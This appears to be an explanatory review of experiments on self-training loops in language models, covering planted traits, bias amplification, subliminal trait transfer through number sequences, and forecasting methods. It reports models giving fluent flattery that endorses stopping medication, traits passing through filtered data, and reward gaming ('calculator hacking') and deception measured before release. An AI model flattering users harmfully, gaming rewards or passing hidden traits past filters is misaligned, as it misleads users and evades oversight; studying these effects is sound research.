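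A direct count is better evidence than the exponent that rare words disappeared from Llama 2's output. The number of different words in use fell from 28,412 to 14,209, but only to 22,847 with quality filtering. The lower exponent suggests that the model used the remaining words more evenly, but it may instead reflect how the team fitted the curve, since their exponent fell at lower temperatures whereas Dubois and colleagues' rose.

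### Frequency or structure?

Liu reports that frequency predicts loss poorly, with a pooled correlation of 0.23, and that depth still predicts loss after correcting for frequency. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation between frequency and speed of loss was also weak, at −0.19. The negative sign means that rarer features tended to disappear faster, as a rare-first theory predicts, although Liu describes it as the wrong sign. If Liu used the same convention for the pooled figure, common features disappeared slightly faster across the five models.

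Liu's features are also a poor test of whether rare features disappear by chance, because none of them was very rare. Even subjunctives, the rarest feature with a published rate, would have appeared about 180 times per round. Drift would typically change that count by 7%, upward as often as downward.

Chance is unlikely to explain the other study's results either. In 50,000 passages, a construction found in one passage per 1,000 still appears about 50 times. Rare constructions probably declined because they were less likely than the alternatives where the model could have used them, so a temperature of 0.8 and three passes over the same text repeatedly made them rarer. If so, an option's frequency only roughly predicts whether sharpening will remove it.

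The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly for the passive. In GPT-2, the passive fell below half of its original rate within two generations, as Liu's hypothesis predicts for a complex construction. In the experiments by Guo, Wu and Yiu, it was among the last constructions to decline, as expected if common constructions last longer. The studies differed in how they measured survival and in their prompts, model size and sampling. Restarted training may also have protected the passive, because every generation began again from weights that had learned it from human text.

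The effects of structure and frequency are hard to separate within either set of features. Among Liu's depth-2 features with published rates, relative clauses were the most common and declined the least. To separate the effects, researchers would need to track simple but rare features, such as semicolons, and complex but common ones, such as relative clauses, under both restarted and continued training with the same prompts and sampler.

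## When is a trait amplified, and when is it only copied or lost?

The language models already used passives, hedges and regular verbs before anyone trained them on their own text. Researchers can also plant a trait, which lets them set its starting strength and follow it across generations. Roe and colleagues planted seven traits. In most cases the trait held steady or faded, which is hard to reconcile with other experiments in which an existing bias grew.

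### Seven planted traits

The traits were a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, a tendency to give harmful advice, and pessimism about Nvidia shares. These are broader than a fondness for dashes, but several have a recognisable style. For example, lucky models write about golden threads, and bliss models call themselves "the Spiral" or "the Flame".

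In each run, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a "seed model" on a small set of model-written examples of the trait. They trained the next model on the seed model's output, and so on. After each cycle, GPT-4o mini scored the model's answers to 12 test questions for the trait and for coherence, each from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth onwards, so a trait that rose and then fell back still counted. A trait that started above 85 couldn't qualify because the scale ends at 100.

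The team used three training methods. In SFT, each model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and the next model learned to reproduce those answers. In document training, which imitates pretraining on a small scale, each model continued neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next model trained on the resulting text. In DPO, the next model learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's.

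### Copying rarely made a trait stronger

When training used documents and restarted from the original weights each time, a trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. The trait was bliss in five of these, pessimism about Nvidia in five and harmful advice in two. In the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, bliss and harmful advice grew with 30 documents per cycle but held steady or faded with 50.

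SFT was just as sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40 examples. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made the results steadier but did not make the trait grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles.

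With samples of only 30 examples, a trait can grow by chance. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait and each successor exactly reproduces the share in its 30 training examples. Random sampling would typically move that share by 9 percentage points per cycle, and by the fourth cycle the share would have risen by 15 points or more in about a fifth of runs. With 1,000 examples, the typical change after four cycles would be only about 3 points, so almost no run would show a rise that large. The comparison is loose because the scores measure how strongly each answer shows the trait, rather than whether it shows it at all. Still, this random drift could produce some of the growth in the smallest samples, and it would explain why growth didn't become more common with more data.

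Roe and colleagues took SFT settings in which a trait had grown and repeated them with new random seeds, which change both the sampled answers and the details of training. When they kept the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. Some decline was to be expected, since they had picked these settings because the first run showed growth. Hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 runs, compared with 7 of 110 for all the other traits combined. Drift would not push most runs in the same direction, so hopelessness must have had some consistent advantage, at least with these seed models.

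In runs that also retrained the seed model, a trait grew in only 1 of 170, but many of the new seed models may never have acquired the trait. For hopelessness, two extra examples (16 instead of 14) moved the seed model from the 5% level on the trait scale to the 40% level, and another two took it past 80%. When the number of examples is this close to the threshold, a different random seed can leave a model with no hopelessness to amplify. The result shows that planting a trait with so few examples is unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens to a trait once a model has it.

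### What growth did to the writing

Where SFT made a trait grow, the writing usually got worse. One lucky model reached nearly the maximum score with answers that were almost entirely emojis. Hopeless Llama models kept repeating "I'm sorry", while a smaller Qwen model repeated single tokens or echoed the question. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit on amplification, because a model that writes like this is of little use.

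Flattery was an exception. The answers stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. They also settled into a template, "You're not just X, you're Y", which closely resembles one of the best-known quirks of commercial chatbots. A bliss model trained with DPO similarly wrote "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Roe and colleagues didn't count these constructions, so nobody knows how much more common they became. But the examples suggest that a stylistic quirk can grow along with a broader trait, even if nobody introduced the quirk deliberately.

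Incoherence probably limits stylistic quirks less, because a model can double its use of em dashes, or open every answer with the same phrase, and still write coherently.

### Preference training made traits grow

DPO gave very different results when each cycle continued from its predecessor's weights. The lucky and bliss traits rose in most settings, sometimes to extreme levels. Contempt for humanity rose moderately, and harmful advice barely rose. These runs used a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 40 to 160 pairs of answers per cycle.

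The training objective shows why the effect can accumulate. For each pair, DPO tries to increase

β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. The chosen answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. Training therefore favoured whatever distinguished the two, including any trace of the planted trait.

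Roe and colleagues used each cycle's starting model as its reference. This is always the original model in restarted training, but it is the predecessor in continued training, so the reference changes as the trait grows, and DPO's β limits only the size of each step. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of answers and each round of DPO adds 0.3 to its log-odds. Restarted training takes it to 13% in every generation, because each model gets one round of training from the original model. Ten rounds of continued training take it to 69%.

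The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Restarting each cycle from the original weights mostly stopped the growth. The one restarted setup that showed an increase used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Continued training still produced growth when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original. Even a small difference between successive models was enough to produce growth, although the earliest models scored about the same as the original.

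The lucky trait didn't grow simply because the model repeated itself. Roe and colleagues measured the effective number of plausible next words, which at first rose along with the trait. It dropped sharply only in the three runs that lost much of their coherence. However, the coherence score didn't capture one change in style: in a DPO run that the judge still rated as fairly coherent, the average sentence had become far shorter by the fourth cycle.

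These experiments always treated the newer model's answer as the winner, to imitate users who consistently prefer the latest model. No person or reward model compared the answers. The results therefore show what such a preference would do, but not whether real users have it. If they do, their choices could amplify any accidental difference between two versions of a chatbot, such as shorter sentences.

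Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training, the repeated fine-tuning of one model. But continued training was not enough by itself in their other experiments. Continued document training produced no significant growth, and in SFT repeats with the original seed model, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 runs with continued training and 20 of 30 with restarted training. DPO with restarts was not enough either. The trait grew reliably only with DPO and continued training together.

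The comparison between DPO and SFT is less controlled. The lucky and bliss DPO runs had more room to rise because they began near the original model's trait scores, whereas many SFT runs began with a trait already well established. SFT also used a peak learning rate 15 times as high as DPO's.

### Political bias in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied biases that a model already had. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then divided the articles into 64-token blocks, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the continuations. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled the political leaning of the generated text.

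Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles, reached 67.6% in the sixth generation of self-training and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35% throughout the self-training, so the additional right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones.

A third of the total rise happened during training on human articles, before the model was trained on any of its own text. Some of the later rise may therefore reflect repeated training on political news. A parallel series trained only on human articles would help separate this effect from that of training on the model's own text.

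The decoding method is a larger problem. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation so that others could replicate the study exactly, but this is an extreme form of sharpening and could turn a slight lean to the right into a strong one. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that decoding can have a large effect. With beam search, a language model in a similar loop became 2.3 times as repetitive as at the start. When the researchers deliberately overfitted the model to keep it closer to its training data, the increase was only 1.4-fold, though the model became much worse at predicting new text.

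Wang and colleagues argue that bias can grow without any sampling error. They divide a model's weights into a biased part and an unbiased part, and show that bias grows when

c = (θ_biased / |θ_biased|) · ∇L < 0.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so a negative c means that the next step strengthens the biased part. This is true almost by definition, and a developer can't use it to predict which biases will have a negative c or to find the biased part of a large model.

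In their simulation, the first model is a distribution of numbers between 0 and 1 that leans towards high values, with an average of 0.6. The next model trains on 100,000 numbers from a symmetrical distribution, with more weight given to numbers to which the first model assigns a higher probability. Each later model trains on its predecessor's output, weighted in the same way. The distribution moves towards 0.6 and narrows with each model, whereas without the weights it stays in place.

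If the weights are the predecessor's probabilities, each round of self-training squares the distribution and rescales it, giving averages of 0.571, 0.583 and 0.591 for the first three models. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect on a distribution. The simulation therefore shows that training can sharpen a distribution even when the sampling doesn't, as in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues in which a model trained on the same answers twice. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning GPT-2 weights its data this way.

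Wang and colleagues also report that the political bias kept growing when they used methods that reduced model collapse, such as accumulating data. They found that the neurons associated with bias only partly overlapped with those associated with collapse. A measure of text quality, like the diversity scores in other experiments, would be a poor way to tell whether a particular habit is spreading.

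### Gender and occupation

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) directly compared restarted and continued training, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. After an initial round of training on the human biographies, the model wrote new training biographies for each of five further rounds. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so nearly half of each training text was still human. In the few-shot version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones.

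In the bias test, each model read a human biography and chose between the person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers took the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. The table shows the overall gap in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference.

| Training after the human round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
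|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Continued, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that continued training amplifies bias more strongly and steadily than restarted training holds only for the seeded version, where the final difference is 1.5 points. In the few-shot version, the gap ended much higher with restarted training but returned almost to its starting level with continued training.

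That return probably happened because the model was losing its abilities. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 24.6%, about the score expected from guessing, and it became less accurate at identifying professions. As a model guesses more, its mistakes for men and women become more alike, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean the bias has faded.

In the restarted, seeded runs, nearly all the increase came in the first round. After that, the gap fluctuated without a clear trend, which looks more like a single jump that persisted than a bias that keeps growing.

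A control experiment strengthens the case that the model-written text widened the gap. When the researchers kept training on the human biographies instead, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points. MMLU scores still fell to 34.6%, so repeated training on a narrow set of texts can damage a model's general abilities without widening the gap.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the results for single professions are erratic. In the restarted, seeded runs, the models were better at recognising female nurses than male ones by 8 points in the third round, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. The study gives only one result for each condition and round, so it is unclear how much of this variation is noise. All four versions had a wider gap than the human control for several rounds, which makes some amplification likely. The ranking of restarted and continued training is much less certain.

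### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also reach the next model through text that doesn't mention it, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. In their experiments, a teacher model that preferred a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, even though the researchers had filtered out any mention of animals.

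In these experiments, transfer required the teacher and student to start from the same model or from models that behaved alike. Changing a network's weights to make it prefer owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a copy of the original network learns to imitate those numbers, some of the same weights can shift in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If both models start with the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student worse by the measure the teacher was trained on.

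Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether such a trait survives repeated copying. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples in which every answer mentioned owls. The resulting teacher continued 30,000 short number sequences, and a filter kept only answers made up of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, used it to produce the next set of numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations. They ran three such lineages, each from a separately trained teacher.

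To measure the preference, each model answered 20 questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each. All the teachers' answers mentioned owls. The share dropped to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. None of the original model's 300 answers mentioned owls. The first drop isn't comparable with the later ones, because only the teachers had learned from text about owls. The decline then slowed, and ten generations are too few to show whether the share would reach zero or level off above it.

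Vo and colleagues also looked for a trace of the owl training inside the models by recording their activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a question. For each student, they calculated the average direction in which owl training had moved the activations of the other two lineages' teachers, then measured how far the student's activations had moved in that direction. In one of the network's later layers, tenth-generation students had still moved 57.5% as far as the teachers.

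The students had trained under Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers replaced it with an empty one, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers. The internal measure fell to about a quarter of the teachers' level but stayed positive for every question. Zhao and colleagues saw a related pattern with goblins. When the training prompt was a persona, goblins mostly appeared under that same prompt.

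A positive reading alone is weak evidence of a hidden preference for owls. A lineage that had lost the trait also gave positive readings under the default prompt, and a direction unrelated to owls gave positive readings in the successful lineages. Vo and colleagues found stronger evidence by taking the difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, then adding it to the original model's activations as it wrote. Under the empty prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers. Differences taken from the failed lineage and from one that had never learned about owls produced no mentions of owls at the same strengths. The students therefore still carried something that could produce the behaviour, even where their own answers showed no sign of it.

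The researchers chose two of the three lineages because the filter kept a high share of their teachers' answers. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, depending on the random seed. They had picked the third lineage in advance. Its owl rate in the tenth generation was 20%, between the other two (18% and 25%), so there is no sign that the selection inflated the final rates. But the average is a poor guide to teachers whose data mostly fail the filter. The lineage that died out had only 444 usable examples. When Vo and colleagues cut a successful lineage's data to the same number, the next generation's owl rate fell from 37% to 4%, measured on a different set of questions.

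A developer who deletes every mention of goblins from a model's answers could therefore still pass on a tendency to mention them, if the next model starts from the same weights. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. These experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Vo and colleagues cite a study by Nief and others, who found that subliminal learning disappeared when all the weights were trained and called the effect an artefact of LoRA. Blank and others also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training, but regard this as a clue to how it works.

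### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares these designs with the two experiments that counted linguistic features under self-training. "B" means billions of parameters, and "selection" means any rule that favoured some outputs over others.

| Experiment | Starting weights | Training data per generation | Selection | Model size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, SFT | Mostly restarted | About 30 to 1,000 answers | None | 4B, 70B | Mostly level or falling |
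| Roe and colleagues, documents | Restarted | Small sets of documents | None | 1B to 32B | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Continued | 40 to 160 pairs | Newer answer wins | 4B | Strong growth in two of four traits |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Restarted | Up to 600 pairs | Newer answer wins | 4B | Mostly level |
| Wang and colleagues | Apparently continued | Continuations of 1,518 articles | None | GPT-2 | Right-leaning share up from 53.7% to 67.6% |
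| Proskurina and colleagues | Restarted | 27,752 biographies | None | 0.5B | Gap up from 13.2 to 17.9 or 18.9 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Continued | 27,752 biographies | None | 0.5B | Gap up from 13.2 to 19.4 or 13.5 |
| Vo and colleagues | Restarted | Up to 30,000 number sequences | Numbers only | 7B | Owl mentions down from 100% to 21.1% |
| Liu | Continued | 3,000 texts | None | 0.1B to 2.8B | Connectives up and passives down in GPT-2 |
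| Guo, Wu and Yiu | Restarted | 50,000 passages | None | 7B | Regular verbs up from 62% to 87% |

The most important difference between the experiments is probably where the trait came from. Roe et al. and Vo et al. planted traits that the original models barely showed, if at all. Each new model restarts from weights without the trait, so imperfect copying tends to pull it back towards its old default. The other experiments involved tendencies that the models already had or could easily learn, such as applying the regular past tense to every verb. Restarting doesn't remove these tendencies, because each new model starts with them.

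This would also reconcile most of the planted-trait results with the theorem by Ren and colleagues, which predicts movement towards hypotheses that the learner already favours. But it doesn't explain why hopelessness grew in most repeats with the same seed model, when the original models had scored only 2 to 4.5 on it. A return to the default also doesn't explain why GPT-2's political bias and the small Qwen model's gender gap rose well above their pretrained levels. Sharpening could explain the political result, because the decoding was deterministic, but it is a less obvious explanation for the gender gap in the biographies, which the model wrote at a temperature of 0.9.

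The effect of the starting weights is clearest in the DPO experiments, where the same model was trained on the same kind of pairs with and without restarts. The effect doesn't hold for training in general, since regular verbs became more common despite restarts, and continued training on documents left planted traits roughly unchanged.

The effect of model size is harder to assess because no experiment followed the same existing bias in a small and a large model with everything else unchanged. The two social biases grew in very small models, while planted traits mostly held steady or faded in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But regular verbs spread in a 7-billion-parameter model. Training methods also differed. Roe and colleagues and Vo and colleagues used LoRA, whereas Proskurina and colleagues trained all the weights.

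Researchers also disagree partly because they set different thresholds for amplification. GPT-2's right-leaning share rose by 13.9 percentage points between the first fine-tuned model and the sixth generation. If Roe and colleagues' 15-point rule applied to that percentage, the best-known example of bias amplification in a language model would count as maintenance.

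## Can the end point be predicted before it appears?

A developer who sees a quirk rise from 2% to 3% of answers may want to know whether it will keep growing, how fast, and where it will stop. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If a reward favours mentions of goblins, they will probably become more common, but they could end up in 5% of answers or in 50%. Researchers can now predict the direction of some changes better than chance, but they have mostly checked where changes stop by using chains of prompts instead of trained models.

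### A one-step response curve

The most direct method is to measure how one generation responds to its training data. A researcher prepares several training sets that differ in how often the quirk appears, trains a separate model on each, and measures how often the quirk appears in each model's output. Plotting the output rates against the training rates gives a response curve. The quirk grows where the output rate is higher than the training rate and shrinks where it is lower. A rate at which the two are equal is a possible end point.

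In an invented example, training data with the quirk in 5% of answers produce a successor that uses it in 6%, and data with 20% produce one that uses it in 15%. The quirk grows from 5% and shrinks from 20%, so it should settle somewhere in between. A straight line through the two results has

slope = (15 − 6) / (20 − 5) = 0.6

output = 3 + 0.6 × input.

Output and input are equal at 3 / (1 − 0.6), or 7.5%. This is the formula for rewriting chains, except that each step is a round of training.

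The slope also determines whether the end point is stable. Each generation keeps 60% of the previous generation's gap from 7.5%, so a model at 8.5%, one point above the end point, has a successor at 8.1%, and later generations move closer to 7.5%. With a slope above 1, the gap would widen instead. If the line also holds below 5%, a quirk that starts at 2% rises to 4.2%, 5.5%, 6.3%, 6.8% and 7.1% over five generations.

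Small measurement errors can change the predicted end point considerably. With 1,000 answers, chance typically shifts a measured rate of 6% by about 0.75 points. If the true output rate was 5.25%, the end point is 5.7%, and if it was 6.75%, the end point is 8.9%. Errors have a larger effect as the slope approaches 1. At a slope of 0.95, moving the whole line up by 0.1 points raises the end point by two points. The climb from 2% to within half a point of 7.5% would also take 47 generations instead of five, so a developer would rarely train enough generations to reach the end point.

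Two measurements can't show whether the curve bends. Suppose inputs of 20%, 50% and 90% give outputs of 16%, 56% and 85%. Joining neighbouring results with straight lines gives an unstable end point at 32% and a stable one at about 72%. A quirk that starts at 30% shrinks, while one that starts at 35% grows until it levels off near 72%. Someone who had measured only 20% and 90% would have predicted a decline from every starting rate. *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026) describes a similar threshold for capability. In one version of its model, a system trained on data it helped produce keeps improving if it starts above the threshold and gets steadily worse if it starts below it.

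Even an accurate curve describes only the average successor. Reali and Griffiths' first experiment with invented names amounts to a response curve for people. Its averages, applied repeatedly from a starting point where one name is seen three or four times out of ten, lead to an even split between the two names, but in the actual chains one name always came to dominate. Individual students differed from the average in both directions, and a student who saw only one name presumably had little reason to use the other. A forecaster therefore needs to train several successors on each set to measure the spread of outputs as well as the average.

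The method also assumes that only the quirk's rate in the training data matters. In the owl experiments, student models picked up a preference for owls from number sequences that never mentioned them. Text from a model that overuses the quirk, filtered down to a 5% rate, may therefore affect a student differently from text by a model whose natural rate is 5%. If each model starts from its predecessor's weights, those weights matter too, so the researcher would have to measure the curve again from later generations.

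### Forecasts from chains of prompts

Running chains of prompts takes less compute than training many successors, so the chains can serve as a substitute. Perez and colleagues estimated the end points from the first ten steps of each chain and compared them by eye with the texts at step 50. The scores had moved towards the predicted points and looked less spread out where the predicted pull was stronger. The estimates changed little when the researchers used 100 starting texts instead of 20, or reworded the instructions.

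This test was lenient because each text at step 50 descended from one of the texts used for the forecast, so predicting no change after step ten might have done nearly as well. The paper gives no numerical error for either prediction. The same chains would allow a stricter check. If each block of ten steps preserves 70% of the remaining differences between starting texts, 50 steps should preserve 0.7^5, or about 17%. A very different figure would mean that the rule changes during the chain.

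Some changes also start too late for a ten-step forecast. In one Mistral-7B chain, hashtags began to take over at step 14. When texts in that group of chains became shorter again, they returned to about their earlier length. The model may therefore have had two stable states, which a single line can't represent.

Researchers can also use iterated learning to discover a model's prior, if a chain of samplers converges on the learners' prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again in a new prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at a temperature of 1, without changing the model's weights. In theory, the predictions should end up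 following GPT-4's expectations about lifespans, whatever the first age was.

A version with coin flips is closer to the problem of predicting how often a quirk will appear. GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and estimated how many of the next 100 would be heads. A program then used that estimate as the probability of heads to generate ten new flips for the next round. By the last round, most estimates were near 0% or 100%. A similar test for a stylistic quirk could give the model ten sentences, some with a dash, and have it write ten more.

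As one check on their results, Zhu and Griffiths estimated when the answers stopped changing, which took between one and eleven rounds, depending on the task. They estimated one round for coins, although the paper describes a gradual shift towards the extremes. For another task, they name the Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. If they also used it for the coins, it could have missed estimates spreading from the middle towards both ends.

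They then compared GPT-4's priors with people's, again by eye, because the earlier studies had published the human results only as graphs. For six everyday quantities, including film running times and cake baking times, the most common answers matched. The shapes of the distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs, where GPT-4 was more accurate than people. The coin result resembled the way people settle on one of two names for an object, but people who watched coin flips in Reali and Griffiths' control experiment mostly returned to an even split. Whether the coin result matches human behavior therefore depends on which experiment is used for comparison.

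In their most useful check, the researchers tested whether the elicited prior helped predict new answers from GPT-4, and it helped only a little. They asked GPT-4 how strongly a protein switched a gene on or off, using samples of different sizes, and tried to predict its judgments with Bayesian models. For proteins that switch a gene on, the model with the elicited prior reached a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a model that treated every strength as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the model with the elicited prior had a slightly larger typical error.

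The method assumes that GPT-4 answers roughly as a Bayesian sampler would, which Zhu and Griffiths say needs further study. Using it to predict a sequence of trained models also assumes that a model treats examples in its prompt the same way as examples in its training data. A researcher could test this by running the prompt chain, publishing the rate it settles on, and only then training the successor models.

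### Can a feature's structure predict its fate?

Liu's structural depth score needs no trial run, because a linguist can assign it to a feature before any training. Liu tested it on five features outside the original 17, including gerunds and clefts, and chose their depths before measuring how fast they declined. The correlation was positive in all three models tested, ranging from 0.16 to 0.53. With only five features, even 0.53 could easily be due to chance. Liu did not publicly register the depths so, as Liu acknowledges, nobody outside the project can confirm when they were chosen.

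In a second check, Liu repeatedly split the original features into two groups and calculated the correlation in one of them. The median correlation was 0.55. This shows only that the pattern doesn't depend on a few features. It wasn't a test on unseen data, because Liu had not fitted the depths to the other group.

The score is unreliable on short runs. After six generations, GPT-2's main run had a correlation of 0.42, but three repeats with different seeds averaged 0.14. The pooled correlation for all five models rose from 0.22 after one generation to about 0.54 by the fifth. Liu therefore advises against using the score as an early warning on a single short run.

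Even a perfect ranking would not show whether a feature will grow, which is what a developer most wants to know. A developer could learn from it that passives will do worse than hedges, but not whether either will grow. Features of the same depth also get the same rank, even if they move in opposite directions, as GPT-2's connectives and exclamation marks did. Several features had no consistent direction across the five models. Liu reports five such features in one place and seven in another.

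Extending an early trend is no more reliable. In the Llama 2 experiment, compositionality rose and then fell. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* points out that a theory of steady amplification does not predict such reversals.

### Looking for the push before training

When a reward drives a quirk's growth, developers can check whether the reward favors the quirk. OpenAI compared the scores of answers with and without creature words only after goblins had spread, when it already knew which words to check. Developers could make the same comparison before a release, but a general audit would have to cover thousands of words and constructions. At the usual 5% significance threshold, an audit of 10,000 words that the reward doesn't favor would flag about 500 by chance. The audit would also have to include answers the model writes later in training, because a preference for goblins can't be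 detected if no answer mentions them.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search preference data without starting from a list of words. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics or styles. They group features that tend to occur together, then look for groups more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They predict that DPO will strengthen those groups.

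They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the open training data for Olmo 3. The predictions for the dataset as a whole accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompts accounted for 58%, perhaps because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method is directly relevant to style because the habits the model acquired from DPO included bold type, emojis, tables and em dashes.

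The result comes from one model, one dataset and one round of training. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the predicted sizes are right, and sizes can be hard to guess from the training data. In another experiment, the team rewrote 5% of the SFT answers to include goblins and added preference pairs that favoured goblins for 5% of the DPO prompts. The model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of test questions, ten times the rate in the data.

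### Forecasts for unseen models

The largest test of such forecasts, *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), concerns misbehaviour. It fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning would increase a failure's rate by more than harmless fine-tuning changed it. The researchers developed their method on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, with datasets they had not used in development.

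In their method, a language model reads samples of the training data and rates how consistently they push towards a particular failure, and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that failure emerged in earlier experiments and how often the model showed it before training. Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, the method assigned the higher probability to the case where it emerged 80% of the time. Leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%, while guessing would score 50%.

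The method's probabilities were less impressive than its ranking. Its Brier score was 0.134. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if not), so lower is better. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals without the statistical model, ranked the cases almost as well but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

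A model's rate before training, used by itself, ranked cases slightly worse than chance. The strongest existing habits therefore may not grow most, but this result came from 1,000-example fine-tuning sets and multiple-choice tests, and style may behave differently.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the size of a change as well. They averaged a model's internal activity over the training data, then added that average to its activity while it answered test questions. This imitates the effect of training without changing any weights. Each dataset carried a hidden preference for something it never mentioned. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named that thing as its favourite.

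| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three cases out of four, but the size was badly wrong for Reagan, and the preference for New York collapsed when it should have grown. With a larger Qwen model, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas, but the actual rate was 63.4%. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result as their prediction, whereas a real forecaster would have to choose the strength beforehand. For Reagan, a slightly higher strength pushed the prediction back down to about 12% or less.

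OpenAI ran a stricter test on a commercial product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed their predictions before seeing the rates in actual use, although they had updated the procedure after the launch.

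The simplest way to predict each rate is to assume that it will stay the same as in the previous model. The simulation came closer than this for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for 8 of those 11. In the worst case, it predicted 1.7 instances of "calculator hacking", a form of gaming the reward, per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved.

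This method requires a finished model, so it can forecast how that model will behave after release, but not how later models will. It would still be useful for quirks, because a developer could count goblins, dashes and stock phrases in the simulated replies and compare the counts with the previous model's before release.

### What defeats a forecast

A response curve holds only for the recipe that produced it. In the example with an end point of 7.5%, replacing a fifth of each training set with human text that has the quirk 1% of the time lowers the end point to 6%, even though the learner is the same. A model at 6% then gives its successor a training set with the quirk at 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%, or 5%, and the successor also comes out at 6%. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the share of real data in each round determines whether a self-trained model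 stays near the original.

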